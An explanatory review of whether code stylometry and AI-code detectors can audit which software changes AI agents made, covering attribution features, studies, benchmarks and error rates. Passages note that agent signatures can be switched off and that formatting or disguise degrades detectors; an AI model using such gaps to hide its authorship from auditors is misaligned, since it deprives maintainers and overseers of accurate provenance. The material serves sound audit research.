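# Can code stylometry serve as an audit for AI-written contributions to software?

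## What is code stylometry, and what would an audit of AI-written code have to show?

Code stylometry infers who or what wrote a piece of source code from measurable habits of style. It grew out of the study of prose, where scholars have long compared word frequencies and sentence patterns to settle who wrote a disputed text. *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry* (Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis, 2026), a survey of the field, locates programmers' habits in code layout, naming, control structures and the organisation of syntax. For most of its history, the field has studied people, such as students, malware authors and anonymous contributors. Now that AI systems write a large part of new code, researchers apply the same methods to them. If a machine's style differs from a person's, stylometry might serve as an audit, a check after the fact on which changes in a codebase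 an AI system made.

### Style in a program

Here are two functions in the programming language Python. Each adds up the positive numbers in a list.

```python
def sum_positive(numbers):
    total = 0
    for number in numbers:
        if number > 0:
            total += number
    return total
```

```python
def f( xs ):
  return sum( [x for x in xs if x>0] )
```

The two functions give the same answer for any list of numbers, but hardly anyone would guess that the same person wrote both. They differ in layout, since the longer one indents by four spaces, while the shorter one indents by two and puts spaces inside its brackets. They also differ in word choice, with `numbers` and `total` in the longer function and `xs` and `x` in the shorter. The remaining differences are grammatical, as the longer function uses a loop with a condition inside it and the shorter one does the whole job in a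 single expression.

Researchers turn each of these differences into numbers, which they call layout, lexical and syntactic features. *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues, 2015) defines a large set of them for C and C++. One of its six layout features is the logarithm of the number of tab characters divided by the length of the file, and another records whether most opening braces start on a new line. The lexical features include how often each word occurs, how often the programmer uses keywords such as `if` and `while`, and the average number of parameters per function.

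Syntactic features require a parser, a program that reads code using the language's grammar and builds an abstract syntax tree (AST). Princeton CITP's *Anonymous programmers can be identified by analyzing coding style* (2015) compares this tree to the parse tree of a sentence. In the tree of `sum_positive`, the function node has a loop beneath it, which contains an `if`, which contains an addition. The tree of `f` has no loop, `if` or addition nodes; its return statement leads to a call of `sum`, which leads to the bracketed expression. Neither tree records spaces or line breaks. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues count the nodes of each type, measure their depth, and count pairs of directly connected nodes, such as a loop and an `if` immediately under it.

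Many projects run a formatter over their code, a tool that rewrites layout to a fixed standard without changing what the program does. Black, a formatter for Python, rewrites whole files and takes almost no account of how they looked before. As a safety measure, according to Black's *The Uncompromising Code Formatter*, it also checks that the new version has an AST effectively equivalent to the old one. Under Black's rules the second function becomes:

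```python
def f(xs):
    return sum([x for x in xs if x > 0])
```

Black has removed the padding and standardized the indentation, but the terse names and the one-line expression remain. A formatter can also change features that aren't classified as layout. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues classify average line length as a lexical feature, although a formatter that wraps long lines will change it. Their syntactic features include the names at the leaves of the syntax tree, so renaming every variable changes "syntactic" measurements without changing the code's structure. What a formatter removes therefore depends on exactly what a classifier measures. Features that survive formatting may still do little to identify an author. Black leaves one-line expressions intact, for example, but a great many programmers write them.

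A classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, can use these features for several tasks. Authorship attribution means predicting which of a set of candidates wrote a piece of code. Authorship verification means predicting whether a claimed author wrote it. An AI-code detector scores code as AI-generated or human-written.

### How a change enters a codebase

Most software projects keep their code in a repository, which stores the files and their history and is usually managed with Git. Each time a contributor records a set of changes, Git creates a commit, which is like a saved version of a shared document with a note attached. According to Git's glossary, a commit includes an author, a committer, a date and a link to the commit or commits before it, as well as the files. The contributor adds a message describing the change. Anyone can compare a commit with its predecessor to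 see the diff, the lines that the change added or removed. Git takes the author's name from the settings on the contributor's machine and does not check it.

A contributor who wants a project to accept a change usually opens a pull request. GitHub's *About pull requests* describes this as a proposal to merge one line of development into another, with a page where others can discuss the diff, run automated tests and ask for revisions. A pull request may hold one commit or dozens. Some projects squash the commits into one when they accept the work, which removes the boundaries between the original commits from the main history.

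Coding agents take part in this process much as people do. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes them as language models connected to development tools that let them inspect a repository, edit files, run tests and revise the result. Examples include Claude Code, Cursor and GitHub's Copilot coding agent. Older assistants completed the line a programmer was typing, but an agent can turn a description of a problem into a finished pull request with little human input.

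Agents often leave an authorship signature, an explicit mark such as a bot account or a line in the commit message reading "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Users can switch many of these marks off. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, sort agents by the traces they leave. Some commit through a registered bot account, some put a fixed phrase in the message, and Aider adds "(aider)" to the developer's name. Others work under the developer's identity, and the only sign of them may be a configuration file elsewhere in the repository. An unsigned commit can therefore come from a person, an agent or both.

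Horikawa and colleagues give the example of a pull request that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines to an open-source media player. The commits carried no agent signature. The maintainer closed the pull request as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor replied that AI tools had supplied only autocompletion. The public evidence doesn't establish which account is right.

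### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each commit a score, and whoever runs it picks a threshold above which a score counts as a flag. Suppose an auditor tries one out on 1,000 commits of known origin, with these invented results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent-made | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Human-written | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The agent share, or base rate, is the fraction of commits that agents made, in this example 100 in 1,000, or 10%. Recall is the fraction of agent-made commits that the detector flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the fraction of human-written commits that it flags, here 90 in 900, or 10%. Precision is the fraction of flagged commits that agents made, here 80 in 170, or about 47%. More than half of the flags are wrong, even though the detector flags only 10% of human commits, because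 human commits outnumber agent commits nine to one.

Researchers also report the ROC AUC, which does not depend on a threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random AI-written item above a random human-written one. If two agent commits score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human commits score 0.6 and 0.2, the agent commit scores higher in three of the four possible agent-human pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. Horikawa and colleagues also report precision and recall, since ROC AUC alone can make a detector look better than it is when agent commits are rare.

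### Four claims an audit might make

"An AI wrote this" can stand for several different claims, and they fail in different ways.

1. AI was involved in this change.
2. This particular agent made it.
3. These lines are the AI's.
4. The list of agent-made changes is complete.

The claim that AI was involved in a change is false if a person wrote the change unaided, but involvement is hard to define. In the media player dispute, both sides could accept that AI was involved, since autocompletion is also AI. They disagreed about how much of the work it did. An auditor who reported only that AI was involved would have told the maintainer nothing new.

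Naming the agent that wrote a change is a stronger claim than saying an AI wrote it, because a different AI may have written it. The risk of error is greatest when a classifier has to choose from a fixed list. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues distinguish a closed world, where the true author is certainly among the candidates, from an open world, where the author may be someone the analyst has never considered. A classifier built for a closed world will still name one of the candidates when the true author is missing. *Fine-Tuning Pre-Trained Code Models for AI-Generated Code Detection* (2026) has the same limitation. It treats identifying the source model as a choice among eleven classes, so code from a model outside those classes can only receive a wrong label. Two agents can also run on the same model, so recognising the model doesn't necessarily identify the agent.

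The claim about lines concerns mixed-authorship files, which contain both human-written and AI-written lines. It is false if a person wrote any of the lines marked as the AI's, or if the AI wrote any line outside the marked passage. It also needs a rule for lines that an AI wrote and a person then edited. Even the programmer can lose track of who wrote which lines. *Choose Your Own Adventure* (Exarhakos, Cheng and Guo, 2026) reports interviews with eight developers who use AI assistants. One complained that new AI output was added in the middle of uncommitted code, which made the two hard to separate later. Another wanted a tool to show which sections were handwritten.

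A claim that the list of AI-written changes is complete is false if even one is missing. In the table, 20 are missing, all among the 830 unflagged commits, so the auditor would have to search those commits as well as the 170 flagged ones. Flagging all 1,000 commits would make the list complete but useless, so completeness is worth having only alongside decent precision. Khosravani and Mockus combine several kinds of trace in their census and still treat the total as a lower bound, because they don't know how many agent commits they missed.

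Competitions for AI-code detectors divide the problem similarly. *mcdok at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Skurla, Macko and Simko, 2026) describes subtasks for detecting machine-written code, identifying the family of models that produced it, and recognizing code that humans and machines wrote together or that someone modified to hide its origin. A good result on one subtask is no evidence of success on another.

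### Ranking and verifying

A detector can be useful without establishing any of the four claims. If agent-made commits tend to score higher than human ones, a reviewer with time to read fifty commits will find more agent work by starting with the highest scores than by picking at random. Errors in such a ranking waste reading time. Verifying authorship means making a claim about one particular change, and an error there may be a false accusation against the person who submitted it. Horikawa and colleagues likewise say that a score can set the order of review but cannot establish who wrote a commit.

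The technical term "authorship verification" blurs this distinction, because the task also produces a score. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) concerns attackers who commit under someone else's name, and acknowledges that a stylometric verifier can only flag deviation from an established norm. If a developer's latest commit looks nothing like the earlier ones, an agent or a colleague may have written it, or the developer may have copied it from a manual or changed habits.

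### Who wants an audit

Open-source projects with rules on AI are the most visible potential users of such an audit. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 such policies and found that 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. How much proof a project needs depends on its rule. QEMU, a machine emulator listed in the catalogue Open Source Says No, declines contributions that are "believed to include or derive from AI generated content", and a reviewer can form that belief on fairly weak evidence. A project that bans people for breaking its rules should want stronger evidence.

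Security reviewers want to know which tools introduce which flaws, because a model's recurring mistake can appear in many projects. Researchers at Georgia Tech trace published vulnerabilities back to the commits that caused them and look there for an AI tool's signature. This method fails if someone has removed the signature, and Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports that the researchers are building models to recognise AI code from the code itself. That amounts to stylometry, and an audit for this purpose would have to show at least that AI was involved, and often which tool was used.

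Licence reviewers worry that a language model may reproduce copyrighted code from its training data almost word for word. They need a complete list of AI-written lines to compare with existing code, because copied code could be among any lines the list misses. A study such as *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026), which examines how agents write software tests, needs a reliable sample of agent commits but not a complete set. Someone estimating how much code agents write can tolerate wrong labels, provided the error rates are known and stable enough to correct for.

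Firms that deploy agents on their own code want to trace a fault to the change that caused it and to the agent that made that change. Because they control the machines the agents run on, they can keep a provenance record, which is evidence of who or what made a change, recorded when the change is made. Style would matter mostly where that record has gaps, as with code from outside contractors or from a tool that an employee used without permission.

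## How does code stylometry identify a human programmer, and how well?

An auditor would borrow methods from research on human programmers. In 1989 Paul Oman and Curtis Cook sorted 18 Pascal programs among their six authors by typographic markers, which are features of how code looks on the page. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification*, an article in *PeerJ Computer Science*, describes their method as a set of formal rules followed by cluster analysis, which groups similar items without using information about who produced them.

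For the next twenty-five years, most studies stayed small. The best earlier result that Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found in 2015 came from Frantzeskou and colleagues, who identified 30 programmers with 97% accuracy by comparing short runs of characters. Their samples were longer and included comments. When Caliskan-Islam and colleagues tried the method on 30 programmers' C++ files, which had no comments, accuracy fell to about 77%. Comparing runs of characters also misses habits such as deep nesting or very long functions, which show only in a program's structure.

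### The 2015 method

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore built their method around the syntax tree. An ordinary C++ compiler front end can parse only complete programs, so they used Joern, a "fuzzy" parser that builds trees for the code it can recognise and skips the rest. This would also help in an audit, since a commit rarely contains a whole program.

The next step is to measure the layout, lexical and syntactic features. For 250 authors with nine files each, this produced about 120,000 features, because every word and every pair of connected syntax-tree nodes in the collection gets its own count. Most of these counts are zero in any one file. The node pairs were the most informative features, and they usually worked about as well alone as the full set.

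So many empty columns slow a classifier down and crowd out the useful ones. The researchers thinned them by calculating each feature's information gain:

IG(A, M) = H(A) − H(A | M)

Here A is the author, M is the feature, and H is Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If four authors are equally likely, the uncertainty is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to identify who wrote a file. If two of the four always indent with tabs and the others never do, checking for tabs leaves two candidates and 1 bit of uncertainty, so the feature has a gain of 1 bit. A feature with the same value in everyone's code has a gain of zero, and the method drops it. Of the 928 features the researchers identified as most important, 44% were syntactic, 1% were layout and the rest were lexical. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* found that reformatting Python code lowered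 accuracy, so layout may matter more in other settings.

The remaining features go to a random forest, a classifier made here of 300 decision trees, which are unrelated to syntax trees. A decision tree is a series of tests, such as whether the average line is longer than some number of characters, and each path through the tests ends in an author's name. Each tree is trained on a random draw of the training files and considers only a few randomly chosen features at each branch, so different trees tend to make different mistakes. Each tree votes on who wrote an unknown file, and the forest picks the author with the most votes. That author's share of the vote is used as a measure of confidence, so 120 votes out of 300 gives a confidence of 40%.

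The researchers tested this on C++ files from Google Code Jam, an annual programming contest. With 250 authors and a mixture of problems from different years, the classifier identified the right author for 98.04% of files, compared with 0.4% for random guessing. With 1,600 authors, its accuracy was still 92.83%.

Accuracy was only 53.91% for 229 Python programmers, although the right author was among the top five candidates 75.69% of the time. The Python experiment used only syntactic features, which probably accounts for part of the gap. *Authorship Attribution of Source Code* (Bogomolov, Kovalenko and colleagues, 2020) reports that the 2015 method scored 72.9% on a different set of 70 Python contestants. The paper's own random forest, which counts names and longer paths through the syntax tree, scored 95.9% on the same 70, so Python code evidently carries plenty of individual style that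 a classifier can detect with the right features.

### Why contest code makes a clean test

If one programmer on a project writes the user interface and another writes the network code, a classifier could tell their files apart by subject alone, so its accuracy would not be evidence that it recognizes style. Contest code avoids this because everyone solves the same tasks. In their main experiment, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues took 250 people who had all solved the same nine problems. They trained the classifier on solutions to eight of the problems and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each problem in turn. All 250 test files in each round solved the same problem, so the classifier could not use subject to tell the programmers apart.

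Accuracy in this version was 95.08%. It was higher for mixed problems, at 98.04%, probably because the features also capture a little of the subject matter, as the researchers suspect. To check whether the features happened to suit the 2014 contest, the researchers applied them to 250 contestants from 2012 and got 96.83%.

Judging by username and country, 25 people appeared to have entered both the 2012 and 2014 contests. A classifier trained on their 2012 files identified 24 of them from a single file written in 2014. In another experiment, 62 programmers were easier to tell apart by their solutions to seven hard problems (99.31% accuracy) than to seven easy ones (95.62%). Harder problems may leave more room for personal choices, in which case routine changes would be hard to attribute.

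All of these figures depend on the true author being on the list. The confidence measure can relax that requirement by rejecting any attribution with too few votes. In a test with 30 known programmers, Caliskan-Islam and colleagues set the cut-off at 15%, and all 420 files by 30 strangers fell below it. Checking a single claimed author was less reliable. When they trained a classifier to separate one person's code from a mixture of other people's, it wrongly attributed about 18% of strangers' files to that person.

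### What changes in real repositories

Contest entries are complete programs, each by one person working alone, with no house style to follow. Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Pastrana and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Improving Code Stylometry Analysis in Underground Forums*, tried the 2015 features on less tidy material. They compared Code Jam files with code from 100 malware repositories on GitHub, each with a single contributor, and with snippets from forums where people trade hacking tools. The share of samples that the classifier attributed correctly was as follows:

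| Candidate authors | Contest code | GitHub code | Forum snippets |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20 | 99% | 81% | 66% |
| 50 | 99% | 63% | 48% |
| 100 | 98% | 55% | 33% |

(The running text of the paper gives looser figures for contest and GitHub code, above 95% and above 60%, and later work often repeats those.)

Short samples explain much of the forum result, since the median snippet had three lines. When the researchers trimmed contest files, accuracy fell steadily below about 90 lines. Sample size can't explain the drop on GitHub, because the files there were longer than the contest files, with a median of 158 lines against 68, and there were more of them per author.

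Wrong labels are one possible explanation, since a repository with a single contributor can still include libraries and borrowed code. Deliberately mislabelling contest files lowered accuracy in proportion. Exact copying seems to have mattered less than one might expect. When Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues split the GitHub code into functions and discarded about a third as near-duplicates, accuracy barely changed.

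The variety of tasks is another possible explanation, and it can raise or lower accuracy. Bogomolov and colleagues use the term "work context" for everything about a project that shapes its code, such as its subject, team and conventions. They got 98% accuracy for 40 Java programmers on GitHub, but each programmer had their own projects, and the training and test files came from the same projects, so the classifier could do well by recognising the project. In a more realistic setup, accuracy was 22% for 21 developers. That is far better than the 5% or so expected from guessing, but too low to justify accusing a colleague.

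Gong and Zhong (2026), in *How challenging it is to identify real code authors*, studied the code closest to what an audit would examine. They collected 14,467 commits made between 2001 and 2021 in five Apache Foundation projects, and treated the lines added in each commit as a sample of its author's code. When they trained a neural network on older commits and tested it on newer ones, the median accuracy was on average 42.98% lower than when they mixed the periods. When they trained it on one project and tested it on another, the average drop was 61.89%. Of the individual style measures they examined, only the proportion of variable names that begin with a lowercase letter showed any stability when a programmer changed projects.

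This seems to conflict with the contestants who were still recognisable after two years, but they were doing the same kind of task in both years, and nobody reviewed their code. People in a shared project change subsystems, adopt new conventions and edit one another's files. In Gong and Zhong's tests, updating the classifier as new commits arrived recovered part of the loss, with an average improvement of 29.33% over time, but this requires a steady supply of commits whose authors are known.

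Rejecting doubtful attributions also discards more code by known programmers outside the contest. Tereszkowski-Kaminski and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 forum users and mixed in snippets by 80 others. A 40% confidence threshold removed 94% of the outsiders' snippets, but also 62% of the snippets by the 20 known users. Conformal prediction, which measures confidence by estimating how well a sample fits an author's known examples, worked better. It rejected 93% of the outsiders' snippets and kept at least some work by 15 of the 20 known users.

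### Short fragments, and what pooling adds

Most commits change only a few lines. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2019) studied pieces of about that size from shared C++ projects on GitHub. They treated each unbroken run of lines by one person as a fragment, wrapped it in a dummy function so that it would parse, and applied the 2015 features. With 104 candidate programmers, they attributed about half of the fragments correctly. *Code stylometry vs formatting and minification* gives the figure as 48.8%, for fragments averaging 4.9 lines.

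The typical fragment is even shorter than that average. An earlier version of the work (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2017) examined one subset in which 54% of the fragments were a single line long. Anyone could have written a line like `return 0;`. Small pieces of a syntax tree are also harder to attribute than large ones. Dauber, Erbacher and Shearer (2021) attributed single nodes with 35.66% accuracy in their test set, and subtrees of at least 33 nodes with 70%.

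Accuracy improves dramatically if an analyst knows that several fragments share an author. The method is to classify each fragment separately, average the vote shares, and pick the candidate with the highest average. Here is an invented example with three candidates:

| | Ana | Ben | Chen |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fragment 1 | 40% | 45% | 15% |
| Fragment 2 | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Average | 45% | 27.5% | 27.5% |

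Fragment 1 on its own points to Ben, but the average points to Ana, because she scores fairly well on both fragments while the votes for the others are scattered. In the 2017 version, which used 106 programmers and started from a higher accuracy than the published one, Dauber and colleagues correctly attributed about 70% of single fragments, 95% of pairs and 99% of groups of fifteen. Pooling also improved a deliberately crude classifier, from 38% on single fragments to 77% on pairs and 99% on groups of fifty.

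Pooling fragments requires that they share an author, which is a problem for an audit. An investigator trying to unmask the owner of an anonymous account can group the fragments by account. But a developer who sometimes uses an agent may commit both their own code and the agent's under one name. The auditor would then have to separate the commits by author before pooling them, which is what the audit is meant to do in the first place. Averaging over a mixed account would blur the two styles. Pooling might still help with a single large pull request if one author wrote all of it.

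### Language models as classifiers

*Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) replaced the hand-made features with language models already trained on large amounts of code. The researchers trained seven such models further on examples labelled by author, drawn from about 12,000 code samples by 463 developers. The samples came from Code Jam, GitHub and LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. The models had between 125 million and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, because the researchers needed weights they could download and retrain.

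A model of this kind converts each sample into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and training moves the embeddings of samples by the same author closer together. Dipongkor and colleagues measured how well similarity scores for pairs of samples by the same author separated from scores for pairs by different authors, on a scale from 0, where the two distributions coincide, to 1, where they do not overlap. On GitHub Java code, the language models reached 0.992 and the neural network of Bogomolov and colleagues reached 0.924. The gap was much wider on the shorter LeetCode samples, at 0.666 against 0.181. Most of the language models were also more robust than the older network to deliberate disguise.

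The newer models extract more information from the same code, but they have the same limits. Among the samples they misattributed, the separation was 0.016, so the embeddings hardly distinguished the programmers. Many of these samples were solutions to problems with one obvious efficient answer, where people converge on the same code. Samples of fewer than 200 tokens (words, symbols or pieces of them) also carried too little information, and many commits are shorter than that.

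In this study, accuracy on LeetCode was 64% for C++ and 94% for C#, even though there was far more C++ to learn from. Dipongkor and colleagues attribute the gap to similarities between different people's C++ solutions. However, the C++ samples came from 142 authors and the C# samples from four, so the comparison can't separate the effect of style from the effect of having so few candidates. One of the four wrote 56 of the roughly 96 C# samples, so a classifier that assigned every C# sample to that person would be right more than half the time.

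### From people to agents

Agents are easier to study than people in one respect. An analyst can give an agent as many problems as the budget allows, including ones that people have already solved, but can't make an anonymous programmer solve nine set problems. With agents, the analyst can therefore repeat the controlled design of the contest experiments and be certain of the authorship labels.

It is less clear what those samples represent. Attribution works on people because each person has unconscious habits. A single AI model writes code for many users and follows their instructions about style. One user may ask for terse names and no comments, while another points the agent to a forty-page style guide. Two commits by the same agent in different projects could easily look less alike than two commits by different people in the same project.

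An audit also changes the list of candidates, because code that an agent didn't write could have come from anyone, including newcomers whose code nobody has collected. An accuracy of 98% on a closed list of 250 programmers gives little idea of how often such a person's code would be mistaken for an agent's.

Finally, AI developers replace their models every few months, often without renaming the product. The Apache contributors' coding styles changed gradually over twenty years, yet classifiers trained on their older commits still lost much of their accuracy. An agent's style can change in a day when its vendor switches models, so an analyst's samples may come from a system that nobody is running a few months later.

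## How do classifiers tell AI-generated code from human code, and do their results carry over to new data?

An AI-code detector sorts code into two classes, AI or human, whereas the largest experiment on identifying human programmers had 1,600 possible authors. Researchers mainly build these detectors by measuring style with hand-made features, retraining neural networks that were pretrained on large amounts of code, or measuring the probability that a language model assigns to the code. The best detectors make very few mistakes on code that resembles their training examples. An audit would apply them to other code, where most of them do much worse.

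### Hand-made style features

In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pordanesh, Bukhari and colleagues tested four published detectors. One of them reuses the 2015 features for human programmers almost unchanged and passes them to XGBoost. Like a random forest, XGBoost combines many decision trees, but it builds them one after another and fits each new tree to the errors left by the earlier ones.

Nirob, Ehsan and colleagues (2026), in *Whitespaces Don't Lie*, used a shorter list of features that are quick to compute, including the average line length, the share of lines that are blank or contain comments, the length and variety of names, and the number of loops and conditions. They tried several classifiers on a benchmark of 600,000 samples, mostly in Python. A random forest did best in validation, with a ROC AUC of 0.995.

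The most useful features were the average number of spaces and tabs at the start of a line, the share of blank lines, and the estimated depth of the syntax tree. All but the tree depth are layout features, which a formatter can change.

### Fine-tuned encoders

An encoder is a neural network that converts code into an embedding, the list of numbers that newer attribution methods also use. CodeBERT, a popular encoder, was first trained on code and its documentation. To turn it into a detector, researchers add a small output layer that converts the embedding into a probability that an AI wrote the code. They then fine-tune the network, which means adjusting its weights to reduce its errors on labelled examples. With this approach, researchers don't have to decide in advance which coding habits matter, but it is hard to find out which ones the network relies on.

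GPTSniffer, which Pordanesh and colleagues also tested, is a version of CodeBERT fine-tuned to recognise code from ChatGPT. DroidDetect starts from a newer encoder, ModernBERT. It comes with DroidCollection, a benchmark of about a million samples in seven programming languages, with AI code from 43 models. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Files*, cite an F1 score of 97.00 out of 100 for the larger version of DroidDetect on that benchmark. F1 combines precision P and recall R, and is high only when both are high:

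F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

It takes less compute to leave the encoder unchanged and train a simple classifier on its embeddings. Nirob and colleagues did this with CodeBERT and got a ROC AUC of 0.994. On their benchmark, this was no better than classifying code by counts of spaces, names and loops.

Encoders do slightly worse on short samples. When Chauhan and Nur (2026), in *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, cut their fine-tuned encoder's input from 512 tokens to 64, its validation score fell from 99.3 to 94.6.

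### Likelihood methods

A language model writes code one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token and usually picking one of the likelier ones. Another language model should therefore assign high probabilities to most of the tokens in that code. Human code is less predictable because people invent abbreviations, leave in debugging lines, or solve problems in roundabout ways. An auditor could run a file through a language model and suspect an AI wrote it if the model assigns unusually high probabilities to the file's tokens.

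Several detectors for prose work this way, and researchers have adapted the idea to code. These methods are zero-shot, meaning they need no labelled examples. DetectCodeGPT, for example, inserts extra spaces and line breaks into code and measures how much less natural it becomes according to a language model.

A lot of code is predictable whoever writes it. After `for i in`, most Python programmers write `range`. A file of standard imports and routine setup code can look machine-made even if a person typed all of it. AI-written code can also be hard for the auditor's model to predict, because the agent may run on a different model and follow instructions that the auditor can't see. Xu and colleagues tested six zero-shot methods on files that AI models had written in full. The ROC AUC was between 0.37 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the methods tended to rate the human files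 as more machine-like than the AI ones.

Xu and colleagues keep the token probabilities but compare two predictions of the same token. They start from one small language model and train two versions of it, one on 6,001 AI-written files and the other on 6,001 human-written counterparts. Each version only learns to predict the next token in its own kind of file. The score of the token x_t, at position t, is

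s_t = log p_AI(x_t | earlier tokens) − log p_human(x_t | earlier tokens)

Here p_AI is the token's probability according to the version trained on AI code, and p_human is its probability according to the version trained on human code. A positive score means that the token is more typical of AI code in that position. Suppose a file contains the line `result = tmp`, and the two versions give these invented probabilities:

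| Token | p_AI | p_human | s_t |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| `result` | 0.20 | 0.05 | +1.39 |
| `=` | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| `tmp` | 0.02 | 0.04 | −0.69 |

The equals sign is by far the most predictable token, so a simple zero-shot method would treat it as evidence of an AI. Here it scores zero, because both versions predict it equally well. The name `result` is evidence of an AI, and `tmp` is weaker evidence of a person. The three scores add up to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, so the line is twice as probable under the AI version as under the human version. A file's score is the average of its tokens' scores, which for this line would be +0.23.

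The subtraction raised the average ROC AUC from 0.522, hardly better than guessing, for the AI version's probabilities alone to 0.838 for the token score. These averages cover all of Xu and colleagues' test files, including some that AI models had only partly written. However, the method needs files labelled as human or AI-written, so, like an encoder, it can fit the peculiarities of a particular collection.

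### Results on new data

Pordanesh and colleagues tested whether published results hold up under other conditions. They took 6,026 Python tasks that people had already solved, about half from open-source GitHub projects and half from programming exercises, and had three AI models from mid-2024 solve them too. They tested four detectors and left out any that they couldn't get to score consistently above 60%, so the four were among the more reproducible.

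The two trained detectors did well when their training and test samples came from the same source. They usually did somewhat worse on code from an AI model that was missing from the training data, and far worse when the tasks came from the other source. These are their F1 scores:

| Detector | Same source | New AI model | New task source |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Style features with XGBoost | 0.83–0.96 | 0.71–0.93 | 0.41–0.51 |
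| GPTSniffer | 0.89–0.99 | 0.78–0.91 | 0.67 |

A detector can get an F1 of 0.67 by labeling every sample as AI-written, if half of the samples are, because its precision is then 50% and its recall is 100%. GPTSniffer came close to doing this on the new tasks, with a precision of about 50% and a recall of 99%.

The two zero-shot detectors have no training data for new code to differ from, but their F1 scores were only 0.20 to 0.71. DetectCodeGPT did worse than in its original evaluation, which used AI models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. Pordanesh and colleagues suspect this is because their own test used larger models.

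In a random forest trained to predict precision from the conditions of each experiment, the combination of task sources had an importance of 0.84, compared with 0.10 for the combination of AI models and 0.07 for the choice of detector. Training on code from more AI models raised the XGBoost detector's recall on Gemini's code but lowered its recall on GPT-4o's.

Rewording the instructions to the AI hardly affected the detectors' performance. With five alternative prompts, the standard deviation of the F1 score was at most 0.04 for every detector. But these prompts asked for things like minimal or self-contained code, which is a much smaller change than telling an agent to follow a project's house style.

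Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026), in *AICD Bench*, built a much larger test, with about two million samples and 77 AI models. In its human-or-AI task, detectors train on solutions to algorithm problems in Python, Java and C++. The test adds other languages and other kinds of code, namely research code and general-purpose software. The researchers measure macro F1, which calculates F1 once with AI code as the target and once with human code as the target, and averages the two. A detector that calls everything AI gets zero for the human half. The average scores of the detectors they tested were:

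| Test code | Macro F1 |
|---|---:|
| Familiar languages, familiar kind of code | 0.63 |
| New languages, familiar kind of code | 0.42 |
| Familiar languages, new kind of code | 0.20 |
| New languages, new kind of code | 0.21 |

On the full test set, the best fine-tuned encoder had a macro F1 of 0.34, while random guessing would score 0.46. A detector can do worse than guessing if the cues it learned are associated with the opposite label in the test data. About 78% of the test samples are human-written, so calling everything AI would score 0.18. Several detectors that used syntax-tree features scored exactly that, and the averages for new kinds of code are not much higher. False positives are the worse error for an audit, and Orel and colleagues found human-written samples that every detector called AI, but no AI-written sample that every detector called human.

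Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose language model, got the highest score on this task, 0.62, when it was simply asked to reason about each sample and decide. It was tested on only 5% of the data, but the result suggests that training on algorithm problems did more harm than good.

ACL's *SemEval-2026 Task 13*, a competition for AI-code detectors, had a similar outcome. Entrants had to build detectors that work in unfamiliar languages and settings, such as a detector trained on contest code that has to find AI code on GitHub. The training set had 500,000 samples, about 91% of them in Python. The benchmark that Nirob and colleagues used appears to be the same data, since it is the same size and also mostly Python. If so, their ROC AUC of 0.995 shows how well a detector can do when the setting stays the same.

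In *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) used embeddings from the GraphCodeBERT encoder and reached a macro F1 of 0.98 in validation but only 0.25 on an early set of 1,000 test samples. A decision tree only two levels deep did better, scoring 0.66 on the full test. Its two features were the share of lines that are comments and the share of verbs among the words in those comments.

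Skurla and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 27 billion parameters. The model scored 0.48 with the usual threshold, which flags a sample if its estimated probability of being AI-written is at least 50%. Raising the threshold to 100% increased the score to 0.70, enough for tenth place among 81 entries. The model's ranking of the samples was evidently more useful than its default threshold, but an auditor would need labelled code from the project being audited to choose a better threshold.

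*Archaeology at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Ispas and Nisioi, 2026) reports a score of 0.74, which placed sixth. Chauhan and Nur report 0.845, down from 0.993 in validation. Their precision and recall imply an accuracy of about 85%, but they report 89.2%, so it's hard to know how far to trust their result.

### Recall at a low false-positive rate

F1 alone is a poor measure of false alarms, and an auditor who may accuse people will want very few of them. Xu and colleagues therefore set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of human-written files, then measured how many AI-written files it caught.

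Their human files came from public repositories. For each one, an AI model wrote a specification, and a model chosen at random from four, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, wrote a new file from the specification without seeing the original. The researchers also made a set of files with four other models, none of which had written any of the training files. Apart from Fast-DetectGPT, which is zero-shot, all the detectors in this table trained on the same collection:

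| Detector | ROC AUC, familiar models | Recall, familiar models | Recall, new models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.376 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| CodeBERT | 0.943 | 48.9% | 37.5% |
| DroidDetect | 0.965 | 67.6% | 64.0% |
| Language model with a classification layer | 0.957 | 61.1% | 48.0% |
| Token score | 0.964 | 79.4% | 80.1% |

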